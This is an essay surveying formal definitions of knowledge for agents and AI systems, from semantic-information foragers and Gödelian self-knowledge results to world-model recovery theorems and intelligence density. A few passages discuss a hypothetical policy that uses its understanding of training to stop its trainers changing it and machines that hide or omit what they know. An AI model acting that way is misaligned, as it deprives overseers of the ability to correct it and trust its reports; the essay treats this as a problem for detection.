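Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated animal looking for food. The animal moves across a square at constant speed, burning fuel as it goes. When it detects food, it turns towards it and keeps going until it has eaten something. It can detect food four times as far away as it can reach. Its viability is its expected lifetime.

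They scrambled its information by adding a random error to the direction it turned. If the error can be anything up to a fraction $\eta$ of a half-turn either way, each detection provides $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits. They simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 values of $\eta$.

With small sensor errors, the forager lived almost as long as with a perfect sensor, but its lifetime fell sharply once the errors passed a threshold. The threshold follows from geometry, because a forager that is slightly off course still passes close enough to reach the food. With a detection range four times its reach, it can be off by up to 14.5 degrees. This gives $\eta \approx 0.080$, or about 3.64 bits per detection, and a more accurate sensor adds little to the forager's lifetime. The threshold was the same at six different speeds, with three other ways of searching for food, and when Sowinski and colleagues used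 percentiles of lifetime instead of the average.

The result is a good illustration, but it relaxes the original definition, which allows no change in viability at all. Even on the safe side of the threshold, a small error makes the forager travel slightly further for its food, so its expected lifetime falls a little. Under the original definition, every bit about direction would therefore be meaningful, and a perfect sensor provides infinitely many bits because it specifies a direction exactly. The figure of 3.64 bits depends on deciding that a small loss of lifetime does not matter.

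*Semantic Information in MC* (2024) applied the theory to a model of bacteria that swim towards food by following chemical gradients. According to *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), research on such models has shown that a bacterium does not need to maximise mutual information to have the best chance of survival. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes synthetic cells as another possible test, since researchers could program them to respond to particular chemical signals.

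### Choosing the system and what it means to survive

Semantic information partly answers Flint's question. It does not depend on how a system encodes information, and it excludes both the marks on the computer's case and recordings that make no difference to the recorder. It can also be applied without first deciding which parts of the system are sensors or beliefs. But someone still has to choose the system's boundary, the timescale, the initial distribution and the viability function.

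The boundary is the least of these problems because Flint's question already specifies a region. It would matter more to someone searching the container for agents not already identified. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest trying different boundaries, timescales and initial distributions, and choosing those that give the most semantic information. They leave open which of their measures to maximise, and the choice could affect the result. In the coin example, giving the agent an unused second report increases its semantic information but not the viability value. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), which also measures information by intervening on a system, treats the boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon as part of the experimenter's specification, and notes that calling something an agent does not determine them.

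The viability function is harder to justify. Sowinski and colleagues say that viability comes from within the system, unlike a utility function, which an outsider imposes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses the viability function, but argue that, unlike most utility functions, it must apply to every physical system, and that staying in existence is a condition for achieving almost any other goal. It may also be possible to derive a viability function from the system's dynamics, for example from the states the system tends to return to.

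That reply leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the viability function. Negative entropy does not require the system to remain the same kind of thing, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses the capacity of a communication channel, which is very different from staying alive. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) avoids the choice by measuring how much the system's future states change after scrambling, whether or not the changes help it to survive. But a recording that nobody plays would then be meaningful if the future states included the recording itself. The user also still has to decide what to scramble and over what timescale.

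Survival is often the wrong goal for Flint's purposes, even if we agree on how to measure it. The computer that tracks the satellite has only one chance to send its message. Scrambling what it has learned would make the message miss but would not make the computer more likely to break down, so its information about the satellite does not count as semantic. The information in the sinking ship's map does not count either, since the storm destroys the ship whatever the map shows.

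The measure does better with deceptive machines. Suppose a policy uses its understanding of its training to keep its trainers from changing it. If survival means keeping its current form, scrambling its information about the training process would make the policy less likely to survive. An investigator who could run the whole system many times could therefore detect this knowledge without trusting anything the policy said.

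The vacuum cleaner with an unused model of human psychology is a harder case. If the model never affects what the machine does, scrambling it changes nothing, whatever goal replaces survival. One could choose an initial distribution that includes situations in which the machine would use the model, but someone would first have to think of those situations. Deciding which to include also raises Garrabrant's difficulty about what an agent "could" do again.

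## What an ideal reasoning machine can know, including about itself

Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that did not rely on a machine's answers, because a machine might have reasons to hide what it understands. In *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Alexander (2020) instead imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that always obeys, and defines its knowledge by what it would tell us. The definition covers only mathematics, but it allows precise statements about what such a machine can know, even about itself.

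### A machine that lists what it knows

The definition uses the language of epistemic arithmetic. Its formulas are built from zero, "the number after", addition, multiplication, equality, variables, the usual logical terms such as "not" and "for all", and the operator $K$ for "I know that". A sentence is a formula that makes a complete claim, such as $1 + 1 = 2$ or $K(1 + 1 = 2)$. If we number all possible computer programs, the language can also describe what they do. For example, "program 57 eventually halts" can be written as a sentence.

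An AGI knows a sentence of epistemic arithmetic (EA) if and only if it would eventually list that sentence in response to the command "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know".

Alexander does not formally define an AGI, but he assumes that it is deterministic, so a program could calculate its output from its input. He also assumes that it understands everyday English, obeys every command, makes no arithmetic mistakes and has unlimited time and memory. If told to recite prime numbers until further notice, it would go on forever, whereas a person would eventually give up. Alexander compares these assumptions to the frictionless planes of physics. Because the machine might learn from new observations while reciting a list, he also assumes that it makes no observations after receiving the command.

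Alexander argues that the definition isn't circular, even though the command contains the word "know", because the machine's response depends on how the machine understands the word, not on how we define it. For example, Bob could define "blurple" as the colour of the card Alice would choose if he showed her a red card and a blue card and demanded the blurple one immediately. Alice has never heard this definition, so her choice can't depend on it. If we said that the machine "groks" the sentences it would list, and left the command as it is, the definition would not even look circular.

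This reply works as long as the person using the definition is separate from the machine. Alexander accepts that a machine could apply the definition to other machines it had built, but not to itself.

### Why a yes-or-no question is not enough

Alexander argues that "quick-knowing" is a poor definition of knowledge for an ideal reasoner. A machine quick-knows a sentence if it would answer yes to the simpler question, "Do you know this sentence?"

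His argument uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If a program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does. But no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. Suppose that the machine quick-knows no falsehoods:

1. The machine is deterministic and answers every question, so a program could calculate all its answers.
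2. Suppose it quick-knew every theorem of Peano arithmetic. It would then say yes to "program $n$ halts" whenever that was true, and no whenever it was false. A program that calculated its answers would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.
3. There is therefore a theorem that the machine does not quick-know. Choose one with the shortest possible proof and call it $\varphi$.
4. If $\varphi$ is an axiom, the machine does not quick-know that axiom.
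5. If $\varphi$ is not an axiom, it follows from two earlier lines of its proof, $\psi$ and $\psi \to \varphi$. Each has a shorter proof, so the machine quick-knows both of them but not $\varphi$.

The machine therefore either misses an axiom or fails to make a one-step inference, and Alexander thinks that an ideal AGI should do neither. A machine that lists its knowledge can avoid both failures. It can work through all possible proofs in Peano arithmetic and list each theorem it proves. Such a list is computably enumerable, meaning that a program can produce it item by item. But there may be no program that can determine, for every sentence, whether that sentence will ever appear. An observer can therefore confirm that the machine knows a sentence by waiting for it to appear, but can't always confirm that the machine does not know one.

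The argument assumes that the machine always answers the yes-or-no question eventually. If it could run forever without answering, it could go through its list and say yes when it reached the sentence. It would then quick-know exactly what it knows by Alexander's definition. The main difference is that the machine has no time limit for listing a sentence. The theorem is a good reason not to define an ideal machine's knowledge by its yes-or-no answers. It doesn't show that such answers are a bad guide to what a real machine knows, since people also sometimes fail to draw obvious conclusions.

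### From knowledge to lists

The definition turns any claim about an AGI's mathematical knowledge into a claim about its list. The principle that knowledge is factive becomes the claim that every sentence on the list is true. Axiom 4 becomes the claim that whenever the machine lists a sentence $\varphi$, it also lists $K\varphi$. Alexander uses these principles to classify machines and doesn't require every AGI to satisfy them, not even factivity.

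For any truthful machine, there must be a program that the machine knows neither to halt nor to run forever. Otherwise, for every program, either "it halts" or "it does not halt" would eventually appear on the list of what the machine knows, and we could solve the halting problem by waiting to see which.

Alexander also uses the definition to restate a measure of intelligence he proposed earlier. It scores a machine by how large an infinite number the machine can recognise as one that a program can describe. The measure makes sense only for truthful machines, because a machine that listed every sentence, true or false, would get the highest possible score.

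### Knowing that one is a machine

The best-known results about the self-knowledge of ideal machines come from a debate about human minds. Gödel proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, those axioms leave some truths unprovable. People often seem able to recognise a truth that the axioms cannot prove, and in 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued on this basis that the mind is not a machine. According to *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018), Gödel himself claimed only that either an ideal human mind can produce mathematics that no machine could, or there are mathematical truths that such a mind can never prove, or both.

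In the 1980s, the logician William Reinhardt asked what an ideal reasoner could consistently know about being a machine. Cheng (2019) distinguishes three claims in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*. In the table, $\mathbf{K}$ is the set of arithmetical sentences that the reasoner knows, and $Th(M_e)$ is the set that machine number $e$ produces. Before a statement in brackets, $\mathbf{K}$ means "the reasoner knows that".

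| Claim | In symbols | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoner's knowledge is the output of some machine | $\exists e\,(\mathbf{K} = Th(M_e))$ | Yes |
| The reasoner knows that its knowledge is the output of some machine | $\mathbf{K}\,\exists e\,(\mathbf{K} = Th(M_e))$ | Yes |
| There is a particular machine whose output the reasoner knows to be its own knowledge | $\exists e\,\mathbf{K}(\mathbf{K} = Th(M_e))$ | No |

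The last two claims differ as knowing that somebody has won the lottery differs from knowing who won. "Consistent" here means consistent with standard assumptions about the reasoner. It knows logic and arithmetic, draws the consequences of what it knows, knows only truths, and knows what it knows. It also knows that it meets these conditions.

Reinhardt proved the first and last results. He also conjectured that the middle claim was consistent, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. A reasoner can therefore know that it is a machine without knowing which one. It also has no general method of finding out, because no program can identify which of all possible programs produce exactly what the reasoner knows.

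Koellner concludes that arguments like Lucas's fail because everything they assume is consistent with the mind being a machine. The results concern an ideal mind that never tires or makes mistakes, and they do not show that the mind is a machine. Koellner is sceptical of the terms of the debate.

If no ideal machine can have a certain kind of knowledge, no ideal AGI can have it either. But a proof that some machine can have a given kind of knowledge may rely on a machine that is not an AGI. Alexander therefore treats Carlson's theorem as evidence rather than proof that an AGI could know that it is a machine.

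### Knowing which machine one is

Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, shows that a machine can know its own code, for example from a printout an engineer gives it, as long as it does not also know that it is truthful, meaning that everything it knows is true. Reinhardt's proof that a machine cannot know its own code had assumed that the machine knows it is truthful.

Let $e$ be the number of the program that lists exactly what the machine knows. By a method of Gödel's, we can construct a sentence $G$ for which Peano arithmetic proves:

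$$G \leftrightarrow \text{program } e \text{ never lists } G$$

The proof that the machine can't know both things about itself has three steps:

1. Suppose that $G$ is false. Then program $e$ lists $G$, so the machine knows $G$. Everything the machine knows is true, so $G$ is true, which is a contradiction. $G$ must therefore be true.
2. Besides logic, this reasoning used only arithmetic, the machine's code and its truthfulness. A machine that knows all of these can reason in the same way, so it knows $G$.
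3. Program $e$ therefore lists $G$, which makes $G$ false. This contradicts the first step.

If the machine knows its code but not that it is truthful, it can't complete the first step. It can prove that $G$ is true if its knowing $G$ would guarantee $G$, but it can't prove $G$ itself. If it knows that it is truthful but not what its code is, it can't connect what program $e$ lists with what it knows. The contradiction resembles the one in Garrabrant's proof that an agent cannot know its own action.

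An otherwise truthful machine that took its own code for granted would become unreliable if it also assumed that it was truthful. It would go through the first step and list $G$, which would make $G$ false. Peano arithmetic can prove that program $e$ lists $G$, so the machine would also list "not $G$". It would then list everything that follows from this contradiction, including $0 = 1$.

But a truthful machine can know its own code. For any number $e$, we can write down the axioms of arithmetic, some principles of knowledge and the statement "my knowledge is whatever program $e$ lists". A program can then list everything that follows from these. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, there is some $e$ for which this program is program $e$. The machine's description of itself is then correct, and Alexander proves everything on its list is true. In *A machine that knows its own code*,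 Alexander (2013) constructs a version that also satisfies axiom 4.

Although the machine does not know that it is truthful in general, it can know this about each sentence already on its list. If it has listed $\varphi$, it can also list "if I know $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", which follows from $\varphi$ by simple logic. However, it can't list "I do not know that $0 = 1$", because that would prove its own consistency, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

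Other machines can know that a machine is truthful even when that machine can't know this itself. Alexander reports that there is a sequence of machines in which each knows the code of every machine, including its own, and knows that the machines before it are truthful, but none knows that it is truthful itself.

### How much the definition covers

Alexander's definition doesn't cover observation, and "the hidden coin is heads" is not a sentence of arithmetic. If we told the machine to list everything it knows about the coin, its list would depend on what it means by "know". After one report of "heads" from the noisy sensor, a machine that counts only certainties as knowledge would leave out "the coin is heads", while a machine with a lower standard would include it.

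The definition works better in arithmetic, because mathematicians mostly agree that knowing a theorem requires a proof. Even there, machines could differ on whether to list the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It holds for every number anyone has checked, but nobody has a generally accepted proof. A machine that accepted overwhelming evidence might list it, while one that required proof would not.

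Alexander regards this flexibility as an advantage. One machine might store everything it knows in a particular memory bank, but a definition based on that memory bank would be useless for a machine built differently, while his applies to both. Because the machine is obedient, it lists exactly what it takes itself to know, so the definition always agrees with the machine's own concept of knowledge.

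But this also means the definition leaves some old problems for the machine to settle, including logical omniscience. If the machine uses "know" to mean "can work out", then by the definition it knows the factors of a very large number before it starts the calculation, because it will eventually list them. If it uses "know" to mean "have already worked out", the list of what it knows is finite. A program can check whether a sentence is on a finite list, so the argument against quick-knowing applies too. If everything on the list is true, the machine has missed an axiom or a one-step inference.

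The definition also assumes that the machine is honest. A machine that deliberately left a theorem off its list would not count as knowing the theorem, even if it used the theorem in its work. The definition therefore doesn't help with Flint's deceptive machines. Alexander avoids the problem by considering only obedient machines, which is reasonable for proving theorems but not for inspecting a machine that somebody has built.

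Even without deception, language models' reports about their knowledge can be inaccurate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it knew an answer, it was wrong only about 4% of the time, but when it said it didn't, it still answered correctly about 82% of the time. GPT 5.2 was wrong on 12% of the questions it said it could answer and right on 54% of those it said it couldn't. Asking models to list what they know can also be unreliable. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models to state facts about subjects from Wikipedia. No model stated more than 35% of the facts in a reference collection, though some of the missing facts may have been ones it did not know. In an earlier study, *Foundations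 of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) had models list what they knew about ancient Babylon, then asked about each new name that came up. GPT-4.1-mini finished in about three hours, but only about a third of the names matched exactly from one run to another. After four days, Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million statements, most of them made up, and still had not finished.

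## Whether a theory of general intelligence needs a definition of knowledge

Language models often misreport what they know, but we can still measure how well they do a task. A theory of intelligence might therefore ignore knowledge and consider only what an agent achieves. Whether that leaves out anything important depends partly on the theory's purpose.

### Intelligence as reward

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known measure of this kind in 2007. It covers the same computable environments as AIXI and gives the same extra weight to simple ones. Let $V(\pi, h)$ be the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$ in the environment $h$, on a scale that never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence is then:

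$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_h 2^{-K(h)}\, V(\pi, h)$$

The formula has no term for knowledge, belief or memory. An agent that knows more will usually score higher, but only because its knowledge helps it earn more reward.

We can apply the same idea to two equally weighted environments, one where the coin is heads and one where it is tails, with the even bet as the only source of reward. An agent that always bets on heads scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.5. An agent that LOOKs first averages 0.9. The traditional analysis needs a justification condition to exclude lucky guesses like William's, and averaging over environments has a similar effect. But the score can't measure information, since an agent that LOOKs and then bets against the report gets the same information and averages only 0.1.

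In *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including knowledge, which they define as "information that is internal to the agent". For example, they argue that a kitchen robot whose only goal is cleanliness must be able to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they go and understand what they are to do well, so that goal should produce all of these abilities.

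Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that this definition is too vague. An agent can be full of false or irrelevant information and still act fairly efficiently, because outside constraints keep it on course. For example, a delivery cart that runs on rails will reach the right shelf whatever it has stored about the warehouse's layout. Requiring the information to be true and relevant would mean specifying the task in detail, because, Glukhov argues, truth and relevance are often matters of degree and depend on the agent's task and environment. A single general reward would then no longer explain the agent's knowledge.

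Glukhov also points out that a robot rewarded only for cleanliness might destroy the utensils, the pets and the family. That is a serious problem with the goal, but the robot would need to know a lot about the household to cause this damage. The example therefore hardly shows that reward fails to produce knowledge.

The objection to the definition is stronger. If any internal information counts as knowledge, a robot that stores random numbers from a screen has plenty of it, and the claim that reward produces knowledge is close to trivial. The claim is much more interesting if knowledge must also be true and relevant, because it then implies that an agent that succeeds at its goals must have accurate information about its environment. This is false for a single easy goal, as the cart shows, but more plausible for an agent that succeeds at many different goals.

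### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Researchers have long disagreed about whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it does not, because an agent can use the world itself as its model by continually observing and reacting. Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970 seems to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that certain agents must have a deterministic policy, which could mean taking the same action in every state.

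Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result. They consider an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals with several steps, and show that its policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, an approximation of the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change over time.
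- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent always sees the current state, and its policy is deterministic.
- A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, or have a choice between such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.
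- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Cohen and colleagues criticised the second assumption for ignoring mistakes that cannot be undone. The last assumption concerns only how well the agent performs, and nothing is assumed about how it works, how it learned or whether it has beliefs.

Let $p$ be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state. For any $n$ above 1, the policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ such that:

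$$|\hat p - p| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, the bound has these values:

| Goal depth | Agent matches the best possible ($\delta = 0$) | At least half the best chance ($\delta = 0.5$) | At least a tenth of the best chance ($\delta = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.03 |

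Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it does better than a fixed fraction of the best possible performance on long enough goals, except when it comes to rare events. If an event has probability $p = 0.01$, the bound on the model's error at depth 51 is 0.02 for an agent with no failures. That is twice the event's probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event.

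### Either-or goals

The proof gives a method for recovering the model, which we can illustrate with a coin that the agent can see. The agent can press a button or turn the coin over by hand. When the coin is heads up, the button turns it to tails with probability 0.3, but we don't know this and want to find out from the agent's behaviour. Call each press with heads up a trial. The coin starts tails up, and we give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

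- press the button first, then get tails in at most $k$ of the next ten trials;
- turn the coin by hand first, then get tails in more than $k$ of the next ten trials.

The agent can always return the coin to heads by hand, so the chance of success depends only on the button. The agent's first action shows which option it has chosen. If $k$ is 2, the second option succeeds with probability 0.62, so the best agent turns the coin. If $k$ is 3, the first option succeeds with probability 0.65, so the best agent presses the button. We raise $k$ from 0 until the agent's first action changes, which happens here at 3. Dividing 3 by the ten trials gives an estimate of 0.3.

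An agent that only has to achieve half the best possible chance could choose the worse option when $k$ is 2 or 3, but not when $k$ is 1 or 4, because the difference is then too large. The change could therefore come anywhere from 2 to 4, and our estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4. Adding trials makes the estimate more accurate. Each trial adds two steps to the goal and the first action adds one, so depth 51 corresponds to 25 trials and depth 5,001 to 2,500.

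Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model. The agent never has to state a probability, and the proof only requires the agent to be competent at goals of this form, not at every goal of the same depth.

### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

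| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped the well-trained agents much more than the poorly trained ones. This makes sense, because more precise questions cannot recover information that an agent never had. At every depth and with every amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The method still worked, probably because the agents did well enough on average.

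The experiment is less useful for settling the dispute with Brooks, because each agent learned an explicit world model and planned with it. The results show that the recovery method, which had access only to the policy, can find a model in agents designed to have one. For agents without an explicit model, the evidence comes from the theorem.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals must be achieved immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its policy implies no bound on any transition probability.

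Suppose the goal is for the coin to be tails up at the next step. The agent needs to know only which action is more likely to achieve this. If pressing the button and turning the coin by hand are equally likely to produce tails, either choice is optimal, whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99. We therefore cannot infer the probability from the policy.

Similarly, if the original coin agent can look only once before the even bet, its best policy is to LOOK and bet on the side reported, whether the sensor is right 51% or 90% of the time. The agent can therefore do well on one bet without knowing how reliable the sensor is. An agent needs more precise information when its goals require it to compare many possible outcomes.

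If knowledge is a consequence of competence, what an agent must know depends on the range of environments it has to handle as well as the range of goals. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together. An agent that receives new goals in the same room can do well just by knowing this. If someone might unplug the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp sets off the buzzer. Richens and colleagues make this point by combining their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt, who showed that agents able to adapt to enough changes in their environment must have learned a causal model. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

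### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that see only part of their environment's state. The first case matters because an agent might seem able to avoid learning by choosing at random, and the second because real agents rarely see the whole state.

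For agents that choose at random, the result requires $\delta$ to be below 1/2. An agent that picks either option with probability 1/2 always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, so with a lower standard it could pass without knowing anything. Below that limit, the agent must favour the better option whenever the difference is large enough. With $m$ trials, which means a depth of $2m+1$, the error is at most:

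$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \quad\text{where } L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.4, the bound is 0.28 at depth 51 and 0.02 at depth 5,001. For a deterministic agent, the original theorem gives 0.13 and 0.013 at the same depths. Choosing at random can make the recovered model less accurate, but the agent still needs to learn.

The same bound holds when the agent can't see the state, even if all states look identical to it. An agent that can't tell heads from tails will still complete ten trials if it presses the button and turns the coin at random for long enough. Only its first action requires knowledge of the button. Cifuentes notes that an agent can therefore achieve a goal without realising that it has.

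The result in this case also depends on defining the goals by the real state of the coin, whether or not the agent can see it. If the goals were about the agent's observations instead, a blind agent could be perfect without knowing anything about the coin or the button. Cifuentes also suspects that the result might fail if the agent had to finish quickly, because acting at random would then be a poor strategy. The extension is correct as stated, but it is weaker evidence about real agents than it first appears, because most of them have deadlines and receive feedback only on what they or their trainers can observe.

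Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The agent chooses between two sequences, such as three successes in a row or seven failures in a row, instead of having an option that covers every sequence with at most $k$ successes. For a perfect deterministic agent, the error then shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$, faster than in the original theorem.

### A consequence of competence, or a definition?

On one reading, these results make a separate definition of knowledge unnecessary. We can define an agent's intelligence by its performance and then prove that an agent with broad enough abilities has accurate information about its environment. Richens and colleagues say that theories of agency can now assume a level of competence instead of a world model. Competence is easier to defend as an assumption because we can measure it. Silver and his co-authors would presumably welcome this, since it gives their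 claim about knowledge some of the precision that Glukhov found missing.

But the theorem doesn't explain how an agent becomes competent. It shows that if training with rewards produces a general agent, the agent's policy will contain a world model, but not that rewards are enough to produce such an agent.

On another reading, the theorem gives a new definition of knowledge. We could say that an agent knows how its environment works, to within a given error, if and only if its policy determines the transition probabilities to within that error. Like Garrabrant's definition, this one would depend on what an agent can do rather than on its beliefs. It would also require accuracy, so a false model would not qualify, and unlike his definition, it would allow degrees of knowledge.

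Richens and colleagues don't make this proposal. They write that they cannot make "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows, and that the theorem does not show whether or how the agent uses the model.

The main objection to the definition is that an agent's policy can contain information that we can use for something new but the agent can't. Suppose an agent has an 11-entry table that lists its first action for each value of $k$ in the button example. We can work out from the table that the button's probability is about 0.3. But if we offered the agent a bet on whether the next press would produce tails, it might not know which side to take.

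One reply is that the agent could apply the method to itself. It could work out what it would do for each value of $k$, calculate the probability and then take the right side of the bet. An agent that could do this would have good reason to claim that it knew the probability, but the definition does not require this ability. An agent that only meets the definition is like a thermostat, from whose state an outsider can infer the temperature. Algorithmic knowledge, by contrast, requires the agent to have a procedure for producing the answer.

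A better reply is that the table works only because the set of goals is so small. An agent that can handle every goal up to a large depth already uses its information for a huge variety of purposes. Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with the depth, so no physically possible table could list what to do for all of them. The objection has much less force against a general agent than against one that is good only at the goals in the proof. The general agent may still be unable to do some things, such as explain how the button works.

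The definition would also exclude some agents that seem to know things, such as one that might have an excellent model but plan so badly that it fails at most goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate what such an agent knows. The ship that sank with an accurate map on board is a similar case. So recoverability from the policy seems to be good evidence of one kind of knowledge, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowledge in general.

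### Knowing and memorising

The agent with the table suggests that knowledge might depend on how an agent produces its answers as well as on whether they are right. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes this idea central. Let $N$ be the number of independent outputs that a system $S$ can produce, where two outputs are independent if having one does not help to describe the other more briefly. Let $C$ be the number of bits needed to describe the system, including its program and stored data. Its intelligence density is:

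$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)}$$

A system knows a domain if $N$ grows without limit as the domain grows while $C$ stays the same, and merely memorises it if the system has to grow with the number of its outputs. Knowledge therefore depends on how the density changes as the domain grows, not on its value for any particular range of questions.

Choi compares several ways of doing arithmetic:

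- A table of products of single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or 700 bits in total, which gives a density of about 0.01. A larger table has a lower density, because the storage grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of entries.
- The usual method for long multiplication needs the same small table and about 100 bits of rules, or 800 bits in total. There are about $10^{2n}$ pairs of numbers with $n$ digits, so the density is about $6.6n/800$. This is 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it has no upper limit.
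- An electronic circuit that adds two numbers needs more components for longer numbers. Its density stays about the same, so by this definition it computes sums without knowing addition.

The last result holds because a program for addition could go on to longer numbers, given enough paper or memory for its working, while the circuit would need rebuilding. Choi doesn't count the paper as part of the system. The result seems odd at first because the program and the circuit give the same answers for all numbers that fit in the circuit.

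One problem with the definition as an account of knowledge is that the formula does not depend on whether the outputs are correct. A program that multiplied two numbers and then always added 1 would have almost the same density as one that multiplied correctly. A program that copied its input would have an even higher density, because it is shorter and produces just as many independent outputs. Choi acknowledges that the measure ignores correctness and treats correctness as a separate question that depends on the domain. But Choi also describes knowing as producing correct outputs across an unlimited range of inputs. The definition would have to include correctness to exclude the copying program. Adding it is easy for arithmetic but much harder for a conversation.

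This matters for language models. Choi classifies them as knowing their domains because their size is fixed while the amount of text they can produce is not. The millions of made-up statements that Llama 4 Scout listed would raise its score as much as true statements would, as long as they were independent of each other.

The definition also doesn't cover single facts. The side of the hidden coin always has two possible values, so there is no growing domain and nothing for an agent to know in Choi's sense. By the same definition, nobody could know a friend's telephone number, because it can only be memorised. "Understanding" or "having learned a skill" might be a better name for what Choi defines.

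Even so, the distinction captures a difference that a score on a limited test would not show. Choi discusses Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a table. For conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000, the table would need $10^{400}$ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If such a machine could exist, it would perform perfectly, but its intelligence density would be practically zero.

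When the range of questions is unlimited, however, competence alone is enough to show knowledge. Choi argues that a finite book of rules for answering questions in Chinese could not list the answers to every arithmetic problem, because there are infinitely many, so it would have to contain a method. Like the theorem of Richens and colleagues, this argument infers something about the inside of a system from what it can do. If Choi is right, an agent of limited size that succeeds across an unlimited domain must know that domain, so knowledge would again follow from a theory based on performance.

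### A definition for engineers

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, take almost the opposite approach to Choi's. They decline to give a philosophical definition and want distinctions that affect how people should build systems. Their working definition is that knowledge is information which

1. relates to other knowledge in an organised way,
2. is reusable outside the situation in which somebody observed it, and
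3. somebody has judged worth keeping for others to use.

A single fact, such as where a paper appeared, can meet all three conditions without any generalisation. But a complete log of an agent's actions is only experience, and a model's confident prediction is only a judgement. For example, a log might show that a payment request timed out and that the agent then found the order had gone through. The log becomes a source of knowledge when the agent extracts the rule that, if a request times out after payment, it should check the order history before trying again.

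Gao and colleagues would store such a rule with the conditions under which it holds, its source and how well it has been tested, so that a later agent could use, check or withdraw it. They want this because companies replace AI agents within months, and what an agent has learned usually disappears with it or stays locked in its parameters.

None of the three conditions requires truth. A false rule that somebody thought worth keeping would count as knowledge until somebody corrected it, which is presumably why the record includes test results. The definition also makes knowledge depend on somebody's judgement about what is useful. Both would be serious faults in an analysis of what it is to know something. They seem acceptable for a shared database, since no engineer could guarantee that every entry was true, and the important thing is to be able to find and fix false ones.

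By this definition, the coin agent's report could go into the database as "one reading of heads from a sensor that is right 90% of the time". The world model we recovered from the agent with the button could not go in, at least until we had written it down. Gao and colleagues call information that exists only in a model's parameters or activations implicit knowledge. They accept that it is indispensable for perception and fluent speech, but point out that nobody can read, cite or correct it directly.

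### Scoring, building and inspecting

These proposals suit different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Comparing agents requires a score, and Legg and Hutter's measure provides one without defining knowledge. It does need rewards, which Orseau objected must come from outside the agent. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find $K(h)$ for every environment, so in practice people use a limited set of tests, and an agent might have memorised the answers. The evaluator can guard against this by asking new questions, and would need something like Choi's distinction only if there were no new questions to ask.

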